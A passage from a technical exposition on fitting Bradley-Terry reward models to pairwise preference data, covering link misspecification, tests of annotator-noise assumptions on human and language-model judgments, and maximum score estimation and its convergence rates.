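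| Fit with *k* = 1 | 0.848 | 0.848 | 0.965 | 0.533 | +0.13 |

The fit correctly puts A above B when A–B comparisons are as frequent as those of each other pair, but it puts B first when they are one twentieth as frequent. The order changes at about one A–B comparison for every ten or eleven of each other pair. Below that frequency, more data in the same proportions cannot correct the order, even though annotators favour A when they compare the two directly.

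The average-win-rate result does not explain the success at *k* = 1, because A and B face different opponents. A is compared with B and C, and B with A and the much weaker D. B has the higher average win rate in these data, 72 percent against 69. The fit still ranks A above B because it adjusts for opponent strength, and here the adjustment is accurate enough despite the wrong link. When all six pairs are equally frequent, the average-win-rate result applies. A wins 79 percent of its comparisons and B 75 percent, and the fitted gap is +0.17.

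### Linear rewards and elliptical features

When the reward is linear in shared features, instead of a separate score for each response, the Bradley-Terry fit is a logistic regression on the feature differences *z*. Its score equations require the misses to average zero after multiplication by each feature difference:

$$E\big[\,z\,\{p(z) - \Lambda(b\cdot z)\}\,\big] = 0,$$

where *p*(*z*) is the true win rate of the first response and *b* is the fitted weight vector. The four-response example is a special case, with one yes-or-no feature per response. A wrong link can therefore produce a wrong order for linear rewards too.

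A Bradley-Terry fit with the wrong link still recovers the reward weights up to scale if the distribution of the features meets a condition that Ruud gave in *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation Despite Misspecifications* (1983). Li and Duan proved a similar result for a broad class of regression methods and an arbitrary link in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (1989). Let *z* be the difference in features between the two responses in a pair, and *w* the true weights. The condition is that for every weight vector *b*, the average of *b*·*z* among pairs with the same true reward difference *w*·*z* is a linear function of that difference. For example, if pairs with a reward difference of 1 have an average length difference of 50 words, pairs with a reward difference of 2 must have an average length difference of 100 words.

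Elliptical distributions satisfy this condition. Their density is constant along ellipses (ellipsoids in higher dimensions) around a common centre, as with the multivariate normal and *t* distributions. For feature differences centred at zero with covariance matrix Σ,

$$E[z \mid w\cdot z = t] = \frac{\Sigma w}{w^\top \Sigma w}\,t ,$$

which is linear in *t*.

The proof compares an arbitrary weight vector *b* with a multiple of the true one. Write *T* = *w*·*z* for the true reward difference. Under the condition, the predicted difference splits into two parts,

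$$b\cdot z = aT + W, \qquad E[W\mid T]=0,$$

for some number *a*. The choice probability depends only on *T*, so *W* contributes nothing to predicting the choice and acts as random error in the prediction. The logistic log-likelihood is strictly concave in the predicted difference, meaning that it curves downward everywhere. By Jensen's inequality, random error around a given prediction then lowers the average log-likelihood. The weight vector *aw*, which predicts *aT* without the error, therefore does at least as well as *b*. If the features are not collinear, the maximum is unique, so it must be a multiple of *w*.

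We still need to show that the multiplier is positive. At *a* = 0, the slope of the average log-likelihood in *a* is proportional to *E*[*T*(2*h*(*T*) − 1)], where *h*(*T*) is the probability that the first response wins. This expectation is positive because *h*(*T*) is above one half when *T* is positive and below one half when *T* is negative. Increasing *a* from zero therefore improves the fit. A negative *a* fits worse than the positive number of the same size because it favors the less likely winner in every pair.

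The weights are correct up to scale, so both the ordering and the relative sizes of the reward differences are correct, and the reward is suitable for policy training. *Slope Consistency of Quasi-Maximum Likelihood* (2025) establishes that the weights are correct up to scale even when the noise distribution depends on the features, as long as it does so only through the reward difference.

Noise that depends on the features in other ways can still bias the weights. Suppose annotators answer almost at random when two responses differ greatly in length. Many pairs with large length differences then have nearly even votes, so the fit gives length too little weight relative to accuracy. This can happen even when the feature differences are normally distributed and a majority of annotators always prefers the better response.

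Real feature differences may also be far from elliptical. A yes-or-no feature, such as whether a response has citations, can only differ by −1, 0 or 1. If responses to coding prompts vary mostly in correctness and responses to creative prompts mostly in style, the combined differences are generally not elliptical, even if they are normal within each group. Shuffling the order of the responses makes the differences symmetric around zero, but not necessarily elliptical.

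An analyst can check part of the condition by plotting each feature difference against the fitted reward difference. If the condition holds, the fitted reward differences are proportional to the true ones, and the average feature difference at each fitted value lies on a straight line. A clear curve is therefore evidence against the condition. Li and Duan similarly propose checking the features for elliptical symmetry as a regression diagnostic. When the averages are not linear, the estimated direction of the weights may be wrong. Duan and Li (1991) bound this error for ordinary least squares in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*.

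A wrong link also affects the standard errors. White notes that the usual likelihood-based tests are invalid under a misspecified model and gives more general ones. Li and Duan show that if the features are elliptically distributed, multiplying the usual test statistic by a correction factor gives valid tests of hypotheses that do not depend on scale, such as whether length has zero weight.

### Logistic regression as a surrogate for maximum score

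*Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) returns to these conditions. It replaces the maximum score estimator's count of correctly predicted choices with a smooth, strictly concave surrogate function. One of its surrogates is the logistic log-likelihood, which makes the method an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit for pairwise comparisons.

Their theorem has three main requirements beyond technical ones:

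- The probability of winning depends on the features only through the reward difference, and exceeds one half exactly when that difference is positive.
- Feature differences near zero occur in every direction, so that any two weight vectors with different directions disagree about some pairs.
- The conditional averages are linear, as in Ruud's condition.

Under these requirements and some regularity conditions, the estimate converges at the root-*n* rate to the true weights up to scale, and its error is approximately normal. The paper presents the first requirement as a consequence of the median assumption, but that assumption alone does not imply it. In the example where noise grows with the length difference, the median is zero, but the probability of winning still depends separately on length.

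The simulations use two features with a correlation of 0.5 and equal true weights. The table gives the root-mean-square error, in radians, in the direction of the weight vector over 10,000 simulated datasets (0.1 radians is about six degrees).

| Distribution of features | Logistic surrogate, *n* = 250 | Logistic surrogate, *n* = 1,000 | Maximum score, *n* = 250 | Maximum score, *n* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
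| Normal | 0.202 | 0.101 | 0.373 | 0.242 |
| *t* with 5 degrees of freedom | 0.176 | 0.088 | 0.342 | 0.218 |
| Laplace | 0.216 | 0.108 | 0.401 | 0.260 |

Quadrupling the data halves the logistic surrogate's error, matching the root-*n* rate. It reduces the maximum score estimator's error by only about 35 percent, close to the 37 percent expected from the cube-root rate.

However, the simulated noise was logistic, so the logistic surrogate was the correctly specified model. The simulations show how much precision maximum score loses in that case, but they do not test whether logistic regression tolerates a wrong link. The probit surrogate, which uses the normal curve, did have the wrong link, and its error at 1,000 comparisons with normal features was 0.082, lower than the correct model's. Standard large-sample theory does not predict this, so the ranking of the surrogates may be particular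 to this design. All three feature distributions were also elliptical, so the simulations do not show what happens when that condition fails.

### Agreement with annotators

Sun and colleagues give a more general defense of Bradley-Terry, based on a property they call order consistency. A reward model should predict the same winner as the true reward. Since nobody observes the true reward, they measure how often the model predicts the annotator's choice. They assume that annotators pick the better response with a probability that is at least one half and increases with the size of the reward difference. They also assume that the same function gives this probability for every comparison and treats both responses alike.

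Any model that predicts a preference from the difference between two scores will reverse its prediction when the responses are swapped, even if it ranks every response backwards. Bradley-Terry has been described as enforcing order consistency because it has this property, but the property doesn't guarantee that it orders responses correctly.

One of their propositions connects agreement with annotators to agreement with the true reward. Suppose a model agrees with annotators on at least a share 1 − δε of comparisons, with ε below 0.15. Suppose also that annotators are right with probability at least

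$$\sqrt{\varepsilon^2+1-3\varepsilon}+\varepsilon$$

on all but a share κ of pairs. The model then orders at least a share 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of pairs correctly.

These requirements are demanding, since the accuracy threshold is above 90 percent for every permitted ε. Under Bradley-Terry, annotators reach that accuracy only when the reward difference is about 2.3 or more. In their own experiments, Sun and colleagues simulate annotators who are wrong 5 to 38 percent of the time and call this range realistic. Even at 5 percent, a model that always predicts the better response agrees with annotators on only 95 percent of new comparisons, and no choice of ε and δ then gives a guarantee above 11 percent.

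A simpler argument gives a much better bound. A model misorders a pair only if it disagrees with the annotator or the annotator is wrong. If each happens on 5 percent of new comparisons, the model misorders at most 10 percent of them. A bound this low still requires very accurate annotators.

With unlimited data, the true ordering has the highest possible agreement with annotators' choices as long as the better response wins more than half the time in every pair. Maximizing agreement therefore recovers the true ordering even when annotators are often wrong. A Bradley-Terry fit maximizes likelihood instead, which can produce a different ordering. In the four-response example with few A–B comparisons, the fit reverses A and B but still agrees with 87.8 percent of choices, compared with 87.9 percent for the true ordering.

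If the model could set each pair's win probability separately, maximizing likelihood would match every true win rate, and so every majority. Liu and colleagues point out that this argument fails when the model is restricted. A reward model is always restricted, however large the neural network, because the reward gap from A to D must equal the gap from A to C plus the gap from C to D.

Munos and colleagues avoid the restriction by training a preference model, which takes both responses as input and predicts the probability that the first wins. With unlimited data and enough capacity, it learns the true win rate of every pair that the data cover, regardless of how often each appears. However, it does not give each response a single score, and its predictions can form cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

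Sun and colleagues propose another alternative, a classifier that sees one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. Its score is the log-odds of winning, so it also ranks responses by average win rate. In their experiments, the classifier selected better responses than Bradley-Terry when more than about 10 percent of the labels were wrong, while Bradley-Terry did better with cleaner labels. The simulated annotators followed the logistic link that Bradley-Terry assumes, so a wrong link cannot explain the classifier's advantage.

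## Testing the noise assumption on annotation data

Each assumption about annotator noise restricts which win rates can occur together, so an analyst can test the assumption without observing the noise directly. If annotators label the same pairs many times, the test doesn't require fitting a reward model. If each pair has only one label, the analyst has to pool comparisons that a fitted reward model treats as alike.

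### Tests with repeated labels

Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of winning equal the reward difference, so log-odds add along a chain of responses and odds multiply:

$$\frac{p_{AC}}{1-p_{AC}} = \frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}}\times\frac{p_{BC}}{1-p_{BC}} .$$

Under Bradley-Terry, the odds that A beats C equal the odds that A beats B times the odds that B beats C. Suppose A beats B 70 percent of the time and B beats C 70 percent of the time. Both odds are 7 to 3, so A must beat C at odds of 49 to 9, or 84.5 percent of the time. If A beats C only 75 percent of the time, no set of rewards can fit all three rates. For three responses, this product rule is the model's only restriction, so a test of it can detect any departure from Bradley-Terry, given enough labels. A violation doesn't show whether the link function has a different shape or the noise varies between pairs.

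The quadruple condition, which the economist Gérard Debreu studied in the 1950s, tests the common-link assumption. It requires that A beats B at least as often as C beats D exactly when A beats C at least as often as B beats D. With a strictly increasing common link, these are statements about reward differences, and adding *r*_B − *r*_C to both sides of one inequality gives the other:

$$r_A - r_B \ge r_C - r_D \iff r_A - r_C \ge r_B - r_D .$$

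Suppose A, B, C and D have rewards 2, 1, 1.6 and 0. A and B are short answers whose noise has standard deviation 0.5, while C and D are long technical answers with standard deviation 1.2. With normal noise, the win rates are:

| Comparison | Reward difference | Standard deviation of noise difference | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1.0 | 0.71 | 92% |
| C against D | 1.6 | 1.70 | 83% |
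| A against C | 0.4 | 1.30 | 62% |
| B against D | 1.0 | 1.30 | 78% |

A beats B more often than C beats D, but A beats C less often than B beats D, so no single link function fits all the pairs. The median assumption still holds because the better response in each pair wins most of the comparisons. This test uses only the order of the win rates, so it can't detect variation in noise that is too small to reverse that order. It also can't distinguish one common link function from another.

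A related restriction, called strong stochastic transitivity, involves only three responses. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, a common link function requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C, because the reward gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps.

Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. It follows if there is a single reward and the noise has a median of zero for every pair. Suppose equal thirds of the annotators rank three responses ABC, BCA and CAB. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, although every annotator is consistent. A cycle like this shows that either there is no single reward or the noise has a nonzero median for some pair, but it doesn't show which. Most differences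 in taste produce no cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) reports a simulation that varied the share of annotators holding each of the six possible rankings, and only about 6 percent of the mixtures were cyclic.

The next table gives the number of labels per pair needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a violation, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. It assumes that labels are independent and that every pair has the same number of them.

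| Restriction | Departure | Labels per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Product rule | A beats C 75% of the time instead of 84.5% | 330 |
| Product rule | Standard normal noise difference, rewards 2, 1 and 0 | 2,600 |
| Quadruple condition | The short and long answers above | 175 |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | Cycle with 67% majorities | 80 |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | Cycle with 55% majorities | 960 |

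The normal link is hard to detect because under it A beats C 97.7 percent of the time, which is close to the 96.6 percent that the product rule predicts. None of these tests can detect a bias that all annotators share, such as a fixed bonus for a confident tone, because the bonus acts as part of the reward.

Combining many pairs reduces the number of labels needed on each. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, show that a fixed number of labels per pair is enough to test Bradley-Terry as the number of items grows. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, extend the approach to other fully specified links. They fit the model to half of the labels, which gives a predicted win rate *F* for each pair. If the first item wins *Z* of the pair's *k* remaining labels, the pair contributes

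$$\frac{Z(Z-1)}{k(k-1)} - 2F\,\frac{Z}{k} + F^2 .$$

The first term is the share of label pairs in which both labels favour the first item, so it estimates the square of the true win rate *p*. The whole expression therefore estimates the average of (*p* − *F*)², apart from error in the fit. This estimate requires at least two labels per pair in the second half. When annotators compare every pair of *n* items, the smallest detectable departure shrinks as 1/√(*nk*), so doubling the number of items helps as much as doubling the labels per pair. The test therefore suits a chatbot leaderboard. A dataset with only two responses per prompt contains no loops, so Bradley-Terry can match any win rates if every response has its own score.

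### Tests with one label per pair

A simple check is to sort comparisons by their fitted reward difference and plot the observed win rate in each group against the logistic curve. Suppose annotators answer at random 10 percent of the time and otherwise follow Bradley-Terry. True reward differences of 1, 3 and 6 are equally common, and the fit recovers the reward up to scale. The random answers make the fit shrink every difference by a factor of 0.63, so the curve is wrong in opposite directions at its two ends:

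| True difference | Fitted difference | Win rate predicted by the fit | Actual win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 65.2% | 70.8% |
| 3 | 1.88 | 86.7% | 90.7% |
| 6 | 3.76 | 97.7% | 94.8% |

With 1,000 comparisons in each group, all three gaps exceed three standard errors. The method in Yamasaki's *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) draws such a curve without fixed groups. It sorts the comparisons by fitted difference and merges neighbours whenever the win rate does not rise, replacing their rates with the average.

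The analyst should use held-out comparisons, because a flexible reward model can exaggerate reward differences on its training data. Errors in the fitted rewards also flatten the plot, even when Bradley-Terry is correct. A plot that matches the logistic curve may still average over noise that differs between pairs. Separate plots for coding and medical prompts, or for small and large length differences, can expose some of that variation.

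Joel Horowitz and Wolfgang Härdle turned this comparison into a formal test in 1994. Let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the first response wins comparison *i* and 0 otherwise, and let *d̂*ᵢ be the fitted reward difference. The test estimates the link at *d̂*ᵢ by averaging the outcomes of other comparisons with similar fitted differences. Call this estimate *F̂*₋ᵢ. With Λ for the logistic curve, *h* for the width of the averaging window and *w* for a weight function, the statistic is

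$$T = \sqrt{h}\,\sum_i w(\hat d_i)\,\big[y_i - \Lambda(\hat d_i)\big]\big[\hat F_{-i}(\hat d_i) - \Lambda(\hat d_i)\big].$$

If the logistic link is correct, the factors are nearly unrelated and *T* is close to normal with mean zero in large samples. If the link is wrong, the factors tend to have the same sign and *T* becomes positive. In the random-answer example, a grouped version of the statistic would be about three standard deviations above zero with 200 comparisons at each reward difference. The test checks whether choice probabilities follow a logistic curve in the fitted reward difference, so it can miss noise that varies between pairs but averages to that curve.

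A comparison of the kind Jerry Hausman proposed in 1978 tests whether the link affects the reward weights. The analyst fits them once by logistic regression and once by a method that leaves the link unknown. Suppose the logistic fit values a point of accuracy at 400 words with a standard error of 15, and the link-free fit values it at 450 words with a standard error of 25. If Bradley-Terry is correct, the logistic estimate is efficient, and the variance of the difference is the link-free variance minus the logistic variance:

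$$\frac{450-400}{\sqrt{25^2-15^2}} = \frac{50}{20} = 2.5 .$$

A value this large would occur about 1 percent of the time if Bradley-Terry were correct. The test cannot detect a wrong common link when the features are elliptically distributed, because both methods then recover the same weights up to scale. If the link-free method assumes a common link, noise that depends on the pair can bias both estimates in similar ways. Maximum score estimation doesn't assume a common link, but the variance formula doesn't apply to it because the estimator's error shrinks at the cube-root rate and is not approximately normal.

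### Human judgments

Annotators often disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets of responses to mostly real user requests. They counted a pair of responses as diverging if annotators chose different winners, leaving out pairs with only ties or slight preferences.

| Dataset | Pairs | Annotators per pair | Diverging pairs | Weighted kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement) |
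|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | about 10,000 | 4 | 39% | 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2 | about 12,000 | 3 to 5 | 24% | 0.39 |

Agreement also depends on the task. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 81 percent agreement for purely human annotation on objective items and 76 percent on subjective ones.

These rates alone don't contradict any of the noise assumptions. Under Bradley-Terry with a reward difference of 2, four independent annotators would fail to agree unanimously 40 percent of the time. The reasons for disagreement are more informative. Zhang and colleagues found that factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced more than 75 percent of disagreements. They linked verbosity to 38 percent of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2, and errors in the responses to only 14 and 24 percent, respectively.

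They also trained Bradley-Terry reward models on every individual label. The models predicted similarly decisive preferences whether annotators had agreed or disagreed, although under Bradley-Terry, evenly divided pairs should have small reward differences. The noise may vary between pairs in a way that no common link function can represent, or the models may have failed to learn which pairs divide people.

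The largest direct test uses Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers from two language models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analyses 1.8 million votes on 129 models. It compares each pair's head-to-head log-odds with the log-odds implied by their results against shared opponents. If the product rule holds, plotting one against the other gives a slope of 1.

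| Relationship between the models | Slope |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.99 |
| Same lab, different generation | 1.10 |
| Different sizes in one generation | 1.23 |
| Different versions of one model | 1.28 |

On average, the product rule fits unrelated models well and fails for related ones. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7 percent of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while Bradley-Terry implied 60.3 percent. Similar models may share many of the quirks that make judgments noisy, and shared quirks cancel when a voter compares the two. That would violate the common-link assumption but not the median assumption. Data from PRISM, in which participants rated several answers to one prompt, are consistent with this explanation: leftover variation in the ratings had a correlation of 0.50 between versions of one model and 0.14 between unrelated models.

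The size of the effect depends on how the analysis treats ties. When Bakshi and colleagues fitted rewards and relationship effects together, log-odds between versions were 1.37 times as large as Bradley-Terry predicted with ties excluded, and 1.19 times as large with ties counted as half a win. In a smaller release from 2025, log-odds were also larger than predicted, by a factor of 1.24 with ties excluded.

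Makur and Singh also applied their 2025 test to Arena votes, repeating it over random splits of the labels. With few models, about 10 percent of the splits exceeded a threshold that only 5 percent were meant to exceed. With 21 models, about 60 percent did, for both the logistic and the normal link. They treated the two display orders as separate comparisons, so a preference for the answer shown first could explain some of the misfit.

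*Ranking Unraveled* (2024) examined triples of Arena models in which model A won a majority against model B, and B won a majority against model C. A Bradley-Terry ranking preserved this order in 77 percent of them. The other 23 percent may reflect chance majorities based on few votes rather than violations of transitivity.

An Arena score describes a model averaged over many prompts, whereas a reward model scores one response to one prompt. Few studies have tested the noise assumption directly on human judgments of individual responses, partly because most datasets have far fewer labels per pair than the tests need. Bakshi and colleagues attempted such a test with 177,467 human comparisons of summaries, allowing for differences in quality among summaries from the same model. Log-odds between two samples from one model were 1.17 times as large as the rest of the data implied. When they fitted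 the training and validation splits separately, the ratio fell to 1.02 in the training split and 1.08 in the validation splits. More similar summaries also received less decisive judgments, the opposite of the Arena pattern, and they call the result inconclusive.

### Language models as annotators

Language models can label the same pair hundreds of times, which makes them easier to test than people. Several studies look for cycles in their choices, but chance can produce many cycles. An annotator who flips a fair coin for each pair produces cycles in 25 percent of triples. An annotator who follows Bradley-Terry exactly and labels each pair once produces cycles in 12.7 percent of triples with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences, therefore compares observed cycles with those in simulations of both kinds of annotator,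 using the same number of comparisons for each pair.

The order of presentation can also create cycles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that inconsistent judgments correlated strongly with the effect of swapping the responses. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) controlled for order and prompt wording. They asked seven open-weight models to compare all pairs among 50 items in each of four tasks: jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and atomic half-lives. They then measured how far the win rates fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, and compared this with the shortfall in choices simulated from a common link function of unknown shape.

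The shortfalls were larger than sampling noise could explain, even with the wording and order fixed. On jokes, the task most like judging responses, the models' median excess ranged from 1.1 to 5.8 percentage points. The simulations only approximate the link, because they estimate it from differences in average win rates, but the excess appeared for every model.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering explains the choices. Violations of strong stochastic transitivity alone don't show this, because noise that varies between pairs can produce them even when every majority choice follows one ordering. A majority cycle is stronger evidence, and the paper gives one from GPT-OSS 20B. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, the model chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

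## Estimating from the direction of choices alone

An analyst who has rejected a common link function can still estimate a linear reward under the median assumption. The maximum score estimator, which Charles Manski introduced in 1975, picks the weights whose predicted winners match the most annotator choices. It uses only the direction of each predicted reward difference.

Let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the first response wins comparison *i* and −1 if it loses, and let *z*ᵢ be the feature differences. Candidate weights *b* predict a win for the first response when *b*·*z*ᵢ is positive, so the share of choices they predict correctly is

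$$A_n(b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\big[\,y_i\,(b\cdot z_i) > 0\,\big].$$

The estimator maximizes this share, called the score, with the scale of *b* fixed, for example by setting one weight to 1.

With unlimited data, the true weights *w* have the highest score. For a pair with feature differences *z*, let *p*(*z*) be the probability that the first response wins. Predicting the first response is correct with probability *p*(*z*), and predicting the second is correct with probability 1 − *p*(*z*). Under the median assumption, *p*(*z*) is above one half exactly when *w*·*z* is positive, so the true weights always make the prediction with the higher probability. Rival weights lose |2*p*(*z*) − 1| on every pair where they predict a different winner:

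$$A(w) - A(b) = E\Big[\,|2p(z)-1|\;\mathbf 1\{w \text{ and } b \text{ predict different winners}\}\Big] \ge 0 .$$

Under Manski's identification conditions, this difference is positive for every rival that is not a multiple of *w*. Mukherjee, Banerjee and Ritov (2019), in *Optimal Linear Discriminators for the Discrete Choice Model in Growing Dimensions*, point out that this is the standard classification problem of finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors.

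According to *Maximum Score Estimation of Preference Parameters for a Binary Choice Model*, the median assumption holds if swapping the two responses' errors leaves their joint distribution unchanged, given the features. The errors may then be correlated, and their spread may differ from pair to pair. The paper also notes that the method shows which response most annotators prefer, but not how large the majority is.

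### A small example

Suppose the reward depends on accuracy and length, and the analyst sets the weight on accuracy to 1. The only unknown is how many extra words a point of accuracy is worth. In each of these nine comparisons, the more accurate response is also the longer one:

| Accuracy gap (points) | Extra words | Extra words per point | Annotator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 100 | More accurate |
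| 1 | 200 | 200 | More accurate |
| 2 | 500 | 250 | Shorter |
| 1 | 320 | 320 | More accurate |
| 2 | 760 | 380 | More accurate |
| 1 | 450 | 450 | Shorter |
| 2 | 960 | 480 | Shorter |
| 1 | 520 | 520 | More accurate |
| 1 | 700 | 700 | Shorter |

If a point is worth 300 words, the model predicts that the more accurate response wins the first three comparisons and loses the other six. Five of those predictions are correct. Counting the same way for every possible value gives:

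| Value of a point (words) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Below 100 | 4 |
| 100 to 200 | 5 |
| 200 to 250 | 6 |
| 250 to 320 | 5 |
| 320 to 380 | 6 |
| 380 to 450 | 7 |
| 450 to 480 | 6 |
| 480 to 520 | 5 |
| 520 to 700 | 6 |
| Above 700 | 5 |

Any value between 380 and 450 words can serve as the estimate, because they all make the same predictions. The third comparison, where the annotator chose the shorter response at only 250 words per point, counts as one error. A Bradley-Terry fit would give such an error more influence the further it lay from the cutoff.

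### Why the error shrinks at the cube-root rate

Now suppose that the responses in every pair differ in accuracy by one point, and that the more accurate one is up to 800 words longer. One point of accuracy truly offsets 400 extra words. Near 400 extra words, let *f* be the share of comparisons per word of extra length, and let *g* be the amount by which the more accurate response's win rate falls with each extra word.

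A candidate value that is too high by δ words makes different predictions only for pairs between 400 and 400 + δ extra words. Annotators are almost evenly divided on these pairs. At *u* words past the cutoff, the shorter response's win rate exceeds the longer one's by about 2*gu*. The expected score therefore falls by

$$\int_0^\delta 2gu\, f\, du = g f \delta^2 .$$

The fall is quadratic because a larger error affects more pairs, and the added pairs have clearer majorities.

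The noise shrinks more slowly. Each affected comparison raises or lowers the number of correct predictions by one, and there are about *nf*δ of them. The standard deviation of the difference in score is therefore about √(*f*δ/*n*), which is proportional to the square root of δ. The data can reject the candidate only when the fall exceeds the noise, and the two are equal at

$$g f\delta^2 = \sqrt{\frac{f\delta}{n}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \delta = \left(\frac{1}{g^2 f\, n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

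With a smooth criterion such as the logistic likelihood, changing the parameters by δ changes each comparison's contribution by an amount proportional to δ. The noise in the average over *n* comparisons is then proportional to δ/√*n*. The expected criterion falls from its maximum by an amount proportional to δ², and setting the two equal gives an estimation error proportional to 1/√*n*.

With the earlier reward weights and logistic noise, *g* is 0.00125. If the density of length differences falls linearly and is three times as high at 0 words as at 800, *f* is also 0.00125. With 1,000 comparisons, δ is 80 words, and halving δ takes eight times as many comparisons.

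Kim and Pollard derived the estimator's large-sample distribution in *Cube Root Asymptotics* (1990). The error, multiplied by the cube root of *n*, converges to the position where a random Gaussian curve minus a parabola is highest. In this example the random curve is Brownian motion, and that position has a standard deviation of 0.51 times δ, or 41 words with 1,000 comparisons.

### A limit on every estimator

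No well-behaved estimator can reach the root-*n* rate under the median assumption alone. Gary Chamberlain proved this in *Asymptotic efficiency in semi-parametric models with censoring* (1986) by showing that the statistical information about the weights is zero.

A change in the noise can hide a change in the weights. Suppose the true value of an accuracy point moves from 400 to 420 words. Win rates must now cross one half at 420, but under the median assumption only those near the cutoff have to change. If they change only within 40 words of 400, about 100 of 1,000 comparisons are affected, and their win rates change by at most 2.5 percentage points. The standard error of a win rate based on 100 comparisons is 5 points, so the two values are hard to distinguish with this data.

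More generally, suppose the cutoff moves by ε and the win rates change only within η words of it. Each win rate in that range changes by about *g*ε, so the evidence from *n* comparisons is proportional to *n*ηε². For a fixed η, the smallest detectable ε is proportional to 1/√(*n*η). But the median assumption sets no minimum for η, so no constant makes the root-*n* rate hold for every permitted kind of noise. If η shrinks in proportion to ε, the evidence is proportional to *n*ε³, and the smallest detectable ε is proportional to 1/∛*n*.

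Mukherjee and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same rate. The worst-case error of any estimator over the class of choice models they consider is at least a constant times the cube root of *k*/*n*, where *k* is the number of weights.

Two kinds of additional assumption can improve the rate. One is that win rates vary smoothly with the features, which prevents a change from being confined to a very narrow band. The other is the common-link assumption, under which the noise cannot change for one group of pairs without changing for all other pairs with the same reward difference. Liu and colleagues note that root-*n* estimators exist for single-index models.

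### Smoothing the score

Horowitz (1992), in *A Smoothed Maximum Score Estimator for the Binary Response Model*, uses smoothness by replacing the step in the score with a gradual rise. The estimator maximizes

$$H_n(b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\, K\!\left(\frac{b\cdot z_i}{h}\right),$$

where *K* rises from 0 to 1, as the normal cumulative distribution function does, and one weight is fixed at 1 or −1. The bandwidth *h* controls the width of the rise. Pairs with a predicted reward difference much larger than *h* count almost as they do in the ordinary score, while closer pairs count partially.

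The bandwidth must shrink as the data grow because, as Horowitz explains in *The ET Interview* (2024), an estimator with a fixed smooth function is not consistent for the weights in the maximum score model. A Bradley-Terry fit uses a fixed smooth function, so it needs extra conditions on the features or the noise to recover the right weights.

The best bandwidth balances two errors. About *nh* comparisons lie close enough to the boundary to matter, so random error is proportional to 1/√(*nh*). Smoothing also introduces a bias proportional to *h*^*s*, where *s* measures how many times the noise distribution and the density of the reward difference can be differentiated near the boundary. The two errors are of the same order when *h* is proportional to *n*^(−1/(2*s*+1)), which gives

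$$\text{error} \propto n^{-s/(2s+1)} .$$

For *s* = 2 the error is proportional to *n*^(−2/5), and as *s* increases the rate approaches root-*n*. Horowitz shows that no estimator converges faster under the same assumptions. The hidden-shift argument gives the same formula. A change of height ε and width η has an *s*th derivative of about ε/η^*s*, so a limit on that derivative means η must be at least proportional to ε^(1/*s*). The evidence is then proportional to *n*ε^(2+1/*s*), and solving for ε gives *n*^(−*s*/(2*s*+1)).

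To benefit from *s* above 2, the analyst needs a *K* that goes below 0 and above 1 in places, so that more of the bias cancels. The data must also be that smooth, which is difficult to verify.

### The data cost compared with Bradley-Terry

The next table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error, measured in words, in the estimated value of an accuracy point. The errors come from large-sample formulas for the example where the true value is 400 words. The noise is logistic, so the Bradley-Terry model is correct. The smoothed estimator uses the normal curve for *K* and the best bandwidth, which is about 90 words with 1,000 comparisons.

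| Comparisons | Correct Bradley-Terry | Smoothed maximum score (*s* = 2) | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 | 22 | 41 |
| 8,000 | 5.3 | 9.8 | 21 |
| 64,000 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 10 |

Matching a Bradley-Terry fit on 1,000 comparisons takes about 20,500 comparisons with maximum score and about 2,700 with the smoothed version. Matching a fit on 8,000 takes about 465,000 and 37,000. Smoothing removes most of the extra comparisons at the sample sizes of typical preference datasets, but these figures assume the ideal bandwidth, which an analyst would have to estimate.

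The table also shows how biased the Bradley-Terry estimate must be before the alternatives are more accurate. If a false noise assumption biases the estimate without changing its variance, then with 1,000 comparisons maximum score is more accurate when the bias exceeds about 38 words, and the smoothed version when it exceeds about 17. With 8,000 comparisons, these thresholds fall to about 20 and 8 words.

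### Computing the estimate

The nine-comparison example required checking only ten ranges, but the number of possibilities grows very quickly with the number of weights. With 1,000 comparisons and ten weights, there can be about 5 × 10²¹ different sets of predictions. Gradient methods don't help, because the score is flat except where it jumps. Methods that try small steps can stop at a peak that isn't the highest. In the example, a search that starts at 600 words stops immediately, because six predictions are correct there and fewer are correct on either side.

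An exact method is mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each comparison gets a variable *a*ᵢ equal to 1 if the weights predict the choice correctly and 0 otherwise. With the scale of *b* fixed, the solver then looks for

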